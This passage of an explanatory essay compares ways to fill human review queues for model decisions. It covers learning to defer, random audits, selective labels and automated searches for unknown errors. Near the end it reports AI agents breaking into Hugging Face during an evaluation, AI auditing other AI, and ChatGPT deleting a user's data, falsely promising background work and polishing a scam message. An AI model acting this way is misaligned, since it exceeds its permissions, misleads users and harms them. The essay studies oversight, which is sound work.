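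They tested the method on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending, and on health insurance records. A second model, with information the first one lacked, stood in for the person. In one test they made this stand-in unreliable by flipping 30% of its predictions for younger defendants, or for male patients in the health data. It was then less accurate overall than the first model, but the best combined systems beat both. The trained router had learned to hand over more cases from the groups on which the stand-in was still reliable. A router that looked only at the first model's uncertainty did worse at every rate of deferral. So a decision-maker who is worse on average can still deserve some of the cases, as long as the router knows which ones. (No actual person took part.)

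### The optimal rule, with two cases

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when every error counts the same. Write M(x) for the chance that the model's best answer to case x is right, H(x) for the chance that the person is right, and c for the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. Keeping the case costs 1 − M(x) on average, and deferring it costs 1 − H(x) + c. The system should therefore defer when

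H(x) − c ≥ M(x).

The formula has no term for how unfamiliar a case is. Unfamiliarity matters only if it changes at least one of the two chances, and it may well lower both.

Suppose a review costs 2% as much as an error, and take one unfamiliar claim and one that is familiar but ambiguous.

| Case | Model right | Person right | Person, less review cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 60% | 45% | 43% | Model |
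| Familiar but ambiguous | 80% | 92% | 90% | Person |

With 1,000 claims of each kind, the model alone would get 1,400 right. Following the rule raises this to 1,520. If the insurer used the same 1,000 reviews on the unfamiliar claims instead, the total would drop to 1,250, which is worse than having no reviewers. A router that sent people whatever the model was least sure about would also send them the unfamiliar claims, because the model is less accurate on those, at 60%.

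When staff have time to review only some claims, the natural extension is to rank claims by H(x) − M(x) and start from the top. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez proved in 2021 that a threshold of this kind is optimal, according to Ruggieri and Pugnana. This ranking differs a good deal from a ranking by difficulty. For example, the minor neck injuries from earlier would come near the bottom if a reviewer can learn no more from the file than the model can, because both would be guessing.

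### What a consistent surrogate guarantees

Researchers also need a way to train a system to follow the rule. The number of errors changes in whole-number steps as the system changes, and minimising it directly is computationally hard. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother function, called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. If there are K ordinary answers, the model outputs K + 1 scores, which a standard formula turns into probabilities q that add up to 1. On a training case where the right answer is y and the person said m, the loss is

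−log q(y) − [m = y] · log q(defer),

where [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term pushes probability towards the right answer. The second pushes it towards deferral, but only on cases the person got right. The system then takes whichever of the K + 1 options has the highest probability.

This works because the loss, averaged over many cases that look the same, is lowest when each ordinary answer gets its true chance of being right divided by 1 + H(x), and deferral gets H(x) divided by 1 + H(x). The shared divisor leaves the order unchanged. If we leave out the cost of review and the possible answers are "pay" and "reject", the probabilities for the unfamiliar claim above are 0.41 and 0.28 for the two answers and 0.31 for deferral, so the model decides. For the ambiguous claim they are 0.42, 0.10 and 0.48, so the person decides.

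A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag prove that theirs is consistent, and they believed this was the first such result for problems with more than two answers. The proof assumes that the model can represent any function and that training reaches the exact minimum of the average loss. They concede that the guarantee may not mean much when the model cannot represent the best rule. For limited models, it would help to know that if the model can represent a classifier and router that make no errors, minimising the surrogate will find such a pair. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, a 2025 paper, points out that losses built on Mozannar and Sontag's lack this property even with a single expert.

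A simpler way to follow the rule is to train a classifier on its own, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two models' confidence. This method is also consistent, but it fits the classifier partly to cases that will go to the person anyway. In a simulation where the classifier could draw only straight boundaries and the person handled one of two groups well, a version of the joint method beat this simpler one by 6.4 percentage points on average.

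They also used crowdworkers' answers for a standard set of small photographs. The joint method reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the comparison of confidence levels and 95.2% for an average annotator working alone. It sent 48% of the photographs to a person, while the comparison sent 21%. The test did not penalize reviews, so it shows that the combination can be more accurate, but not that the method gains more accuracy per review.

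### CoDoC

The best-known medical demonstration is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. For regulatory or commercial reasons, hospitals often aren't allowed to alter the diagnostic AI they buy, so they can't train it jointly with a router. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and adds a small router that uses only the model's confidence score.

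The router learns from past cases that record the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It divides these cases into four groups, by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinicians said so, and estimates how the AI's scores are distributed in each group. From these distributions it calculates whether the clinicians or the AI would do better at each possible score, given a chosen weighting of missed disease against false alarms, and it defers to the clinicians where they would do better. Because few patients had the disease (243 of the 12,169 British cases used to fit the router), the researchers smoothed the estimates. Without smoothing, many different thresholds fitted the past cases equally well.

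The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England, of whom 414 had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each scan, with arbitration where needed.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers and arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
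| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

In both CoDoC rows, deferred cases go to the usual double reading. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with no loss of detection and 66% less work for clinicians, though the percentages in the table imply a fall in false positives closer to a fifth. On tuberculosis chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no router working from the confidence score could have made a significant difference.

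These results strongly support the principle that the right division of cases can beat either party alone. But they come from old records of clinicians reading scans in the ordinary way, and clinicians might not read a queue selected by CoDoC as well. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical" when it announced the system. The design also has a weakness with new kinds of case. It treats any two scans with the same score alike, so if an unfamiliar scan gets a score at which the AI is usually right, the AI decides it.

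Dvijotham and colleagues released their code, and later research has developed their approach of adding a router to a finished model. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), Soen, Thobaben and colleagues train a router that compares where the model does well with where the expert does well. They found it competitive with existing methods and more robust when they corrupted the data in various ways. They also warn that simple rules based on the model's score can fail when the experts are specialists or when the cases change.

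### Several people, changing staff and fatigue

The theory above has one person, who is always available and always equally good. Three papers from 2026 drop parts of this picture.

With several experts, the optimal rule barely changes. The system compares its own chance of being right with that of the best expert for the case. But Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that consistent surrogates can still train badly. One existing method rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right, and lowers the scores of the others who were right. A generalist who starts slightly ahead can therefore keep a specialist's score low permanently. This would be a problem at the insurer, where an investigator who knows forged documents might be the only person worth sending a strange invoice to. Montreuil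 and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating each expert's chance of being right separately, and in their simulations this method did not suppress rare specialists.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study how to route cases when the available experts change over time. Their router learns as it works and, as in a bandit problem, receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. It therefore picks at random among the answers and the available experts in a small share of rounds. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, the router's average shortfall per round against the best single linear scoring rule shrinks to zero. That rule may itself be poor at spotting anything new.

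People also get tired. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their rule is the same as before, except that the person's chance of being right depends on the time as well as the case. One version of their router tracks the person's recent record and gives the model more cases when the person's performance declines.

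They tested it on photographs, with simulated annotators whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real ones. It beat ordinary learning to defer by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. When they replayed the real annotators' answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session, since the router lost at most 0.36 points when the researchers withheld all information about how the person was doing. That information helped more when the person departed from the usual pattern.

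Mou and colleagues concede that a router that rarely defers to a tired person cannot detect when that person has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also warn that such a router reduces human oversight whenever it rates the person as unreliable, which is dangerous if the model is the one making mistakes.

### The data this requires

Every version of the method has to estimate both H(x) and M(x), which requires cases with a known correct answer, the model's answer and the person's answer. Because getting expert answers for a whole dataset may be too expensive, Mozannar and Sontag suggest having the expert answer a sample, then training a model on that sample to predict where the expert would err on the rest.

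Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, explain why this often fails in practice. In online fraud detection, analysts might review only the 5% of purchases that the model was unsure about. Their record on those purchases is weak evidence of how they would do on the other 95%, so the company has no sound basis for estimating the missing judgments. A company that already sends its analysts the doubtful cases therefore cannot switch to learning to defer with the data it has. It would have to pay analysts to judge many purchases that they would normally never see.

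The correct answer can also be missing, because a company that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call such data selective labels. Leitão and colleagues add that joint training makes a system fragile, because a classifier that has learned to ignore the cases it passes to analysts will be of little use on them if the analysts are away.

The guarantees also assume that future cases come from the same source as the training cases. Mozannar and Sontag's proofs draw both from one fixed distribution, so they don't cover kinds of cases absent from it. This limit is in some tension with how researchers present the method. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (2026) opens with the failures of AI on out-of-distribution inputs and offers learning to defer as the remedy. The consistency theorems can't show whether trained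 routers actually hand over such inputs, so experiments have to test it.

The worked example obscures the same difficulty by stating that the model is right on 60% of the unfamiliar claims and the person on 45%. Nobody could know those figures until both had judged a fair number of such claims and the insurer had established the truth about them. By then the claims would hardly be unfamiliar. For a really new kind of case, the router has to extrapolate both figures from other kinds of cases.

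### Can retraining fix it?

Defenders of the method can reply that if the world changes, the organisation can collect new cases and retrain the router. This works well where the truth comes out regardless of who made the decision. A cardholder who sees a purchase they never made will usually complain, whether a model or an analyst let it through. But the CoDoC study followed women for up to 39 months to establish who had cancer, and complete labels for a new type of scanner might take as long.

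The forged invoices are harder, because a new kind of case has no labels yet, and the system may never produce any. The router leaves the 150 confident errors with the model, and the insurer pays those claims. No honest customer has lost anything, so nobody complains, and the claims enter the records as genuine. Reviewers may well pay the few forgeries that reach them, too. When the insurer retrains the system on this month's records, the system learns to treat both the model and the reviewers as reliable on such invoices. Leitão and colleagues point out more generally that a learning-to-defer system cannot update itself from the data it produces, because the cases it kept have no human answer and differ from the ones it deferred.

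The rule values a review only for the decision on the case at hand, like a bandit player who always takes the option that looks best so far. In the worked example, sending one unfamiliar claim to a person is equivalent to adding 0.17 of an error, with 0.15 from lost accuracy and 0.02 for the reviewer's time. If the review had a one-in-100 chance of exposing a new fraud, it would be worthwhile as long as the discovery prevented more than 17 later errors. The forged invoices cause 150 confident errors a month. Mozannar and Sontag's framework allows any penalty for a deferral, so an insurer could in principle subtract a bonus for what it might learn, but it would have to estimate the value of discovering a fraud that nobody has imagined.

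The rule seems right for the large majority of cases, where the organisation has plenty of evidence about who does better. It is also a useful warning against assuming that people must be good at cases that are unfamiliar to machines. It is weakest on the first few cases of a new kind. Dang's and Mou's groups both propose repairing their own versions of the rule by having the router sometimes pass up the option that looks best, to see what happens.

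## The case for showing people cases the model did not choose

A random audit turns the occasional exploration that Dang's and Mou's groups propose into a standing rule by reserving part of an organisation's reviews for cases drawn at random. Supporters argue that if a model selects every case for review, the queue will omit the cases on which the model is confidently wrong. They can hold this view without believing that people are good at spotting novelty or that the average random case is worth a reviewer's time.

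Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the usual practice for a model that recognises cats. A person checks the photos the model is unsure about, but "if the system is certain, a person is not asked". Under this practice, nobody reviews the insurer's 150 confident errors.

### Labels that never arrive

Selective labels are a problem because someone's decision about a case determines whether anyone learns the truth about it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain what a model learns from such data. Let X be what the insurer knows about a claim, let Y be 1 if the claim is fraudulent, and let D be 1 if someone investigated it. The insurer wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a claim is fraudulent given what the insurer knows about it. But only investigated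 claims have labels, so the model learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same chance among claims that looked suspicious enough to investigate.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. If investigators only look at claims with missing paperwork, another million investigations will give a very precise fraud rate for those claims but no information about claims whose paperwork is complete and forged. Statisticians can often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of case, but only if every kind had some chance of being sampled. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that selective labels usually break this condition, because experts never examine the cases they find obvious.

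De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which calls to investigate, and only the investigated calls have data on whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest inferring missing outcomes from the workers' own judgement. Where workers would investigate a type of call less than 5% of the time, the method labels those calls as not leading to a placement. This is sensible if the workers agree because they are experts. At the insurer it would backfire, because staff would consistently pay the forged invoices out of shared ignorance, and the method would label the forgeries as genuine. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions to future work.

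Retraining doesn't solve the problem either. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated a lender that can find out whether applicants repay only by approving them. One group made up 15% of applicants, and the lender's initial data contained no member of the group who had repaid. In the basic version of the simulation, the lender retrained its model in each of 12 periods but approved none of the group. A lender that started with representative data approved 58.6% of the group.

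The faulty lender could not have seen this in its own records. Chien and colleagues scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random good applicant above a random bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On applicants whose outcomes the lender could observe, the faulty model scored 0.795, slightly better than the other lender's 0.779. On an unbiased sample of applicants, it scored 0.671, while the other lender's model scored 0.777. Also approving a random 1% of the people the faulty lender would have refused repaired a good part of the damage, though far from all of it. The score on the unbiased sample rose to 0.738, and approvals in the group rose to 14.6%.

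Unlike a lender, an insurer learns the truth about the claims it distrusts. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show how this can go wrong even without a new kind of fraud. In their simulation, each claim has two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. The chance of fraud rises with θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where the true weights θ₁ and θ₂ are both 1. The insurer doesn't know the weights and starts by guessing that they are 2 and 1.

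Suppose the insurer always investigates the claim that looks most likely to be fraudulent, which is always one with x₁ = x₂ = 1. The chance of fraud in such a claim depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the insurer can learn that they add up to 2 but not what each one is. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit everything it sees and still give wrong predictions for most other claims. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, the insurer's estimates settled on wrong values.

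Revelas and colleagues propose drawing claims at random, with probability proportional to how likely each one seems to be fraudulent. In the same simulation, this rule recovered the true weights. They conjecture that a selection rule will learn the truth as long as the investigated claims keep varying enough to separate the effects of the characteristics, but have not proved it.

The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that the same extreme claim is always available. A real insurer can choose only from the claims that arrive each month, so its investigations will vary somewhat even if it always picks the likeliest frauds. The proposed remedy is also less effective at catching forged invoices than at correcting misjudged weights. If the model gives each of the 150 forged claims a 1% chance of fraud and the average claim a 5% chance, the randomized rule is only a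 fifth as likely to pick a forged claim as a plain random draw.

### The odds of catching the forgeries

If the insurer audits n of its 100,000 claims at random, each forged claim escapes with a probability of 1 − n/100,000. The chance that at least one of the 150 gets into the audit is therefore roughly

1 − (1 − n/100,000)¹⁵⁰.

A reviewer who audits a claim with a forged invoice may still pay the claim, just as the model did. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that reviewers recognise one forged invoice in five.

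| Random audit | Forged claims expected among those drawn | Chance of including at least one | Chance that a reviewer recognises one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.75 | 53% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 78% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 95% | 45% |

Even if the insurer gave up all its other reviews, it would probably miss the fraud that month. If the forger keeps up the same pace, an audit of 500 claims a month has a 95% chance of including a confidently paid forgery within four months, but the insurer would have paid hundreds of them by then.

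The audit also takes reviews away from claims the model flagged as doubtful. In the earlier example, the 2,000 claims with the lowest confidence contained 800 of the model's 5,000 errors. Suppose the insurer stops reviewing the 500 of these that the model is least unsure about, which contain 150 errors, and reviews 500 random claims instead, which contain about 22. The audit then leaves about 128 more errors uncorrected each month. With a 14% chance of exposing the forgeries, it breaks even if the discovery prevents about 900 later errors, or six months' worth of confidently paid forgeries. If reviewers recognised every forged invoice they saw, preventing less than two months' worth would be enough. The value of the audit therefore depends heavily on how good reviewers are at noticing something new.

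The ordinary queue might also expose this fraud. The model classifies 50 of the forged claims with low confidence. If it classifies 10,000 claims that way in total, the queue has room for a fifth of them, so reviewers might see about ten forgeries. A random audit of 500 claims would add only 0.75 on average. The case for random audits is much stronger when the model classifies every forged claim with high confidence, because a queue sorted by confidence is then very unlikely to include any of them.

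### From a sample to an error rate

A random audit can also show how many errors the model is making in total, even if it catches few of them. The reviewed claims are not typical, because most of them are there for being doubtful, but the insurer can correct for this if it knows each claim's chance of selection. The method is called inverse-probability weighting. Let N be the number of claims, let pᵢ be the probability that the insurer selects claim i for review, and let eᵢ be 1 if the model got that claim wrong and 0 if not. Then

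estimated error rate = (1/N) · Σ eᵢ / pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the reviewed claims. An error that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten errors, since on average nine others like it went unseen.

Suppose the insurer reviews the 1,500 most doubtful claims and 500 drawn at random from the other 98,500. The doubtful claims were certain to be selected, so each of the 650 errors found among them counts once. Each of the other claims had a 1 in 197 chance of being selected, so each error found in the random sample counts 197 times. If reviewers find 22 errors in that sample, the estimate is 650 + 22 × 197 = 4,984 errors, or 5.0% of all claims. Without the weights, the insurer would see 672 errors in 2,000 reviews and might conclude that its model is wrong about a third of the time.

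The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many draws. Each error enters the sample with probability pᵢ and is counted 1/pᵢ times when it does, so its average count is exactly one. A single draw can still be well off. With 22 errors in the random part, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.2% to 6.8%.

The formula does not work if some claims have no chance of selection, so a queue chosen entirely by the model can't produce such an estimate, however long it is. The estimate also counts only the errors that reviewers recognise. If reviewers would also pay a forged invoice, the audit records the model's decision to pay it as correct, and the estimated error rate is too low.

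Random reviews also help with learning to defer. Leitão and colleagues complained that companies lack human judgments on the cases the model handles, and a random audit supplies some every month.

### Mixing chance with targeting

Tax agencies face the insurer's problem on a much larger scale, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used both targeted and random audits. It uses targeted audits to collect unpaid tax. For the random audits, it selects about 15,000 returns a year, drawing separately from different classes of taxpayer. It uses these to find new kinds of misreporting, estimate the total amount of unpaid tax and train the model that selects returns for targeted audits.

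In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population, so they knew what an audit of any return would find. Each simulated year, a selection rule picked 600 of more than 10,000 returns and estimated the average underreported tax.

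Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, uses a model to predict how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in. It sorts the returns into bins by a score based on that prediction, picks a bin at random, favouring those with high scores, and then picks a return at random from that bin. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, so the weighting formula applies.

| Selection rule | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
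|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest prediction | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest prediction, with some random picks | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling removed almost all the bias and lost only about 5% of the revenue, compared with about 70% for an all-random policy. These results are good evidence that an organisation can keep some randomness in its selection without losing much of the revenue from targeting.

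They don't support every claim for exploration, however. The purely greedy rule found the most tax, although its lead over the two mixed rules was within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues think the returns varied so much from year to year that the greedy rule explored by accident, and they warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. The greedy rule's weakness was its misleading picture of the returns nobody had audited.

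Adaptive bin sampling's estimates were right on average, but in any one year they were often further off than the greedy rule's. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 31% for adaptive bin sampling, 19% for the greedy rule and 10% for the greedy rule with some random picks, which used a model to fill in the unaudited returns. An insurer might well prefer that last rule. Henderson and colleagues reject it for tax policy because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small, and a government agency may need an estimate it can defend.

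Exploration need not be random. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied how a Fortune 500 company chose which applicants to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the company's recruiters with two models. One selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other selected applicants by the most optimistic estimate of that chance that the data allowed, so between two applicants with the same prediction, it favored the one whose prediction was less certain. Both models learned from the interview results.

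An estimated 10% of the applicants whom recruiters selected for interviews were hired, compared with 32% for the ordinary model and 27% for the exploring one. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the recruiters' selections, 4.2% of the ordinary model's and 24.3% of the exploring model's. The company had interviewed few such applicants before, so the exploring model had more to learn about them. Exploring led to about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the ordinary model, but still far more than the recruiters' selections did.

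Labels were selective here too, because the company never found out how applicants it didn't interview would have done. Li, Raymond and Bergman used inverse-probability weighting, which estimates outcomes for rejected applicants from those of similar applicants who were interviewed. These estimates would be misleading if screeners had chosen people using helpful information that wasn't in the data. But the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that screeners weren't using such information.

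The study makes a strong case for exploring, but its exploring model selects the cases it is uncertain about. It would find a promising applicant from an unfamiliar background, but probably not one from a group that it had wrongly rated low with high confidence. Finding the second applicant requires selecting cases by something other than the model's uncertainty.

In content moderation, the review queue can also overflow. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model a system where posts continue to attract viewers while they wait for review, and the system learns only from posts that people have reviewed. They first consider a rule that, like the exploring model in the hiring study, uses optimistic estimates to decide what to send for review.

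Lykouris and Weng show by example how this rule can fail. Text posts are harmful half the time and circulate for long periods. Videos are harmful 95% of the time, but they circulate for a much shorter time and start arriving only once many text posts are waiting. The system estimates how much harm reviewing each post could prevent now, and the estimate is always higher for text. They prove that over T periods, the probability that reviewers never see a video is at least 1 − 2/T. When this happens, the system never learns that videos are harmful and leaves them all up.

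Their remedy is a second queue of at most one post, which reviewers take before anything else. The system puts a post there when it can't determine whether posts of that type are harmful on average. The number of posts sent there grows only with the logarithm of T, so learning takes up a shrinking share of the reviewers' time. Lykouris and Weng also argue against setting aside a fixed group of reviewers to label posts, because the number of posts fluctuates and the group would sometimes be idle when the main queue needed help. This is a fair criticism of a rigid monthly audit. But their method relies on a known list of types, and it stops prioritizing a type for review once it has enough labels. If the system mistook a new kind of harmful video for a familiar harmless type, the video would get no priority. Only continued random sampling would guarantee such videos some chance of review.

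### Rare errors and dull cases

One objection to random review is that it wastes time when errors are rare. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that catches 95% of web pages containing hate speech, when one page in a thousand contains it. Only one page in 20,000 is then hate speech that the classifier has missed, so reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one. They would also read about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged. A small audit that finds no errors also gives little reassurance. If 500 random claims include no forged invoices, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 600 of its 100,000 claims have them.

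One reply is to sample some groups more heavily than others, which is called stratified sampling. Suppose 10,000 of the insurer's claims involve a repair invoice, and the insurer uses half of its 500 random reviews for those. The chance of including at least one of the 150 confidently paid forgeries rises from 53% to about 98%. If the forgeries were among the other 90,000 claims, the chance would drop to about 34%. So stratification helps a great deal if the insurer has a rough idea of where errors might be, and a wrong guess does limited harm as long as every group still gets some reviews. The weighting formula still gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate because the selection probabilities are known.

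The insurer could also sample by confidence. According to Attenberg and colleagues, the standard way to check a classifier is to divide its scores into equal bands and draw the same number of cases from each. This finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes more doubtful cases, but the model was already unsure about most of those errors. Shifting the sample further towards low-confidence cases finds still more errors but fewer unknown unknowns. It also makes the estimated error rate unstable. If a confident decision has a one-in-10,000 chance of selection and is wrong, that one claim adds 10,000 errors to the estimate. Henderson and colleagues deal with this by setting a minimum selection probability for every bin, and an insurer that weights its audit by confidence should probably do the same.

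A different reply is to search for errors rather than wait for them. In Beat the Machine, Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find web pages that would fool a classifier. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, with more for errors it had made confidently. The researchers had to revise the rules several times. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easy to find. The researchers then created a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier had missed.

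For adult content, the classifier was wrong about more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 16% of a random sample spread evenly across its scores. For hate speech the figures were 27% and 9%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were severe, meaning that the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with complete confidence. The errors also seemed to form coherent groups, so finding one could lead to others.

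These are impressive results for a cheap method, but the workers knew what hate speech looks like and could search the whole web for it. Claims reviewers can't search for forged invoices in the same way. The closest equivalent would be to pay staff to write fake claims that get past the model, and one of them might think of forging an invoice before any reviewer recognised a real one. The method also gives no error rate, because nobody knows how likely each page was to be submitted.

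Lakkaraju and colleagues use an algorithm to search for a model's errors and ask people only to label the cases it picks. The algorithm starts from the cases the model has confidently put in one class. It groups them by their features and the model's confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then treats the groups as the arms of a bandit. After trying each group once, it repeatedly picks the one with the best combination of errors found so far and remaining uncertainty, and has a person label a random case from that group. As it finds fewer new errors in a group, it lowers its estimate for that group and moves on to others.

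For one test, the researchers built the dog-and-cat classifier from their illustration and had the algorithm search the pictures that the classifier had confidently labeled as cats. The algorithm spent many of its picks on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and fewer on white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. It did better than picking at random, picking the cases with the lowest confidence, or picking those least like the training data, even though the last method had access to the training data and the algorithm did not.

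As Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, no algorithm can beat a random search unless the errors cluster and the recorded features distinguish the clusters. The forged invoices probably do cluster, since they share a method, but the bandit can't target them if nothing in the insurer's data separates them from genuine ones. The search also used a large number of labels, equal to 20% of the confident cases. If the insurer's model is confident about 90,000 claims a month, that would be 18,000 reviews, nine times what the insurer's staff can do. And the bandit learns of an error only when a person recognises it, so it would stop sampling a group of forgeries that reviewers kept approving.

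*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods. An algorithm summarises the model's confident predictions as simple rules, and workers try to find cases that contradict them. At the insurer, a rule might be "pay if the invoice comes from a registered garage", and a suspicious employee could see at once how someone might exploit it.

An organisation that has found some confident errors still has to prevent new ones. Correcting the labels of those errors teaches the model about them and very similar cases. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) had people or a language model study such errors, suggest what had caused them and what else might cause similar errors, and write new training examples based on those causes. Retraining small text classifiers on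 people's examples cut confident errors by 15.8%, while retraining them on GPT-3.5's cut confident errors by 22.4% at less than a tenth of the cost. GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, so if people still have any advantage in this work, it is more likely to be in recognising the original errors than in suggesting causes and writing examples.

Random review also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. More than half of the all-random tax audits found less than $200. Reviewers who see mostly correct decisions may also stop looking closely. Chien and colleagues add that a randomly approved borrower may be unable to repay and end up worse off, and that treating two identical applicants differently because of a draw can seem unfair. These objections are serious when the audit changes what happens to someone, but they matter less when a person can check a decision without delaying it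 and reverse it only if it proves wrong. For example, an insurer can pay an audited claim on time and have someone read the file afterwards, so an honest customer need never know about the audit.

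## The case for letting models search for the unfamiliar

People read slowly and their time is expensive, so a random audit leaves most cases unread, whereas models can read nearly everything. The fourth rule for filling the review queue therefore has models search the whole stream for anything unfamiliar, while people confirm what the models find, investigate the causes and set policy. Supporters add that people stop paying attention when they have to approve things too often, and that unfamiliar cases tend to arrive together, too many for any review team to handle one at a time.

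### Reading the whole stream

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them. METR gave much of the analysis to AI, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

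A model that reads every case can also compare them with one another. Suppose the 200 forged invoices at the insurer come from different garages but share the same slightly unusual layout. A reviewer who meets one in a random audit sees an ordinary invoice. A model that reads all 100,000 claims could notice that 200 supposedly unrelated garages use the same template, even though the model that decides the claims is confident about most of those 200.

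METR knew that something had gone wrong, but searching for failures that nobody has noticed is harder. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations. Models that act as judges, without a list of failures to look for, search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could explain the change, and quote the evidence. AI then groups their diagnoses into common themes.

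In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT supplied code that deleted whole rows, without asking for confirmation or making a backup, and the user later reported that all their data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times, so the user waited for hours. A third user got the same needless follow-up question at the end of eight messages in a row. Each question was harmless on its own, so a reviewer who saw only one message would have had no reason to object.

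Conversations in which the user's mood declined were roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan checked the judges' findings by comparing them across three versions of ChatGPT, and they matched known differences, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. More capable judges also did better on a test set labelled by human experts. GPT-5 found more of the real failures than the older o3 and o1 models, without a matching rise in false alarms, and rated their seriousness more as the experts did. Sheahan expects this kind of search to keep improving as models do.

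This is strong evidence that models can find kinds of failure that nobody specified in advance. But the search depended partly on users noticing that something was wrong. A wrong answer that pleases the user might never trigger a search, however harmful it is. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a request for a gift card in what was likely a romance scam. The judges examined the case only because the scammer's messages sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls it a fortunate catch.

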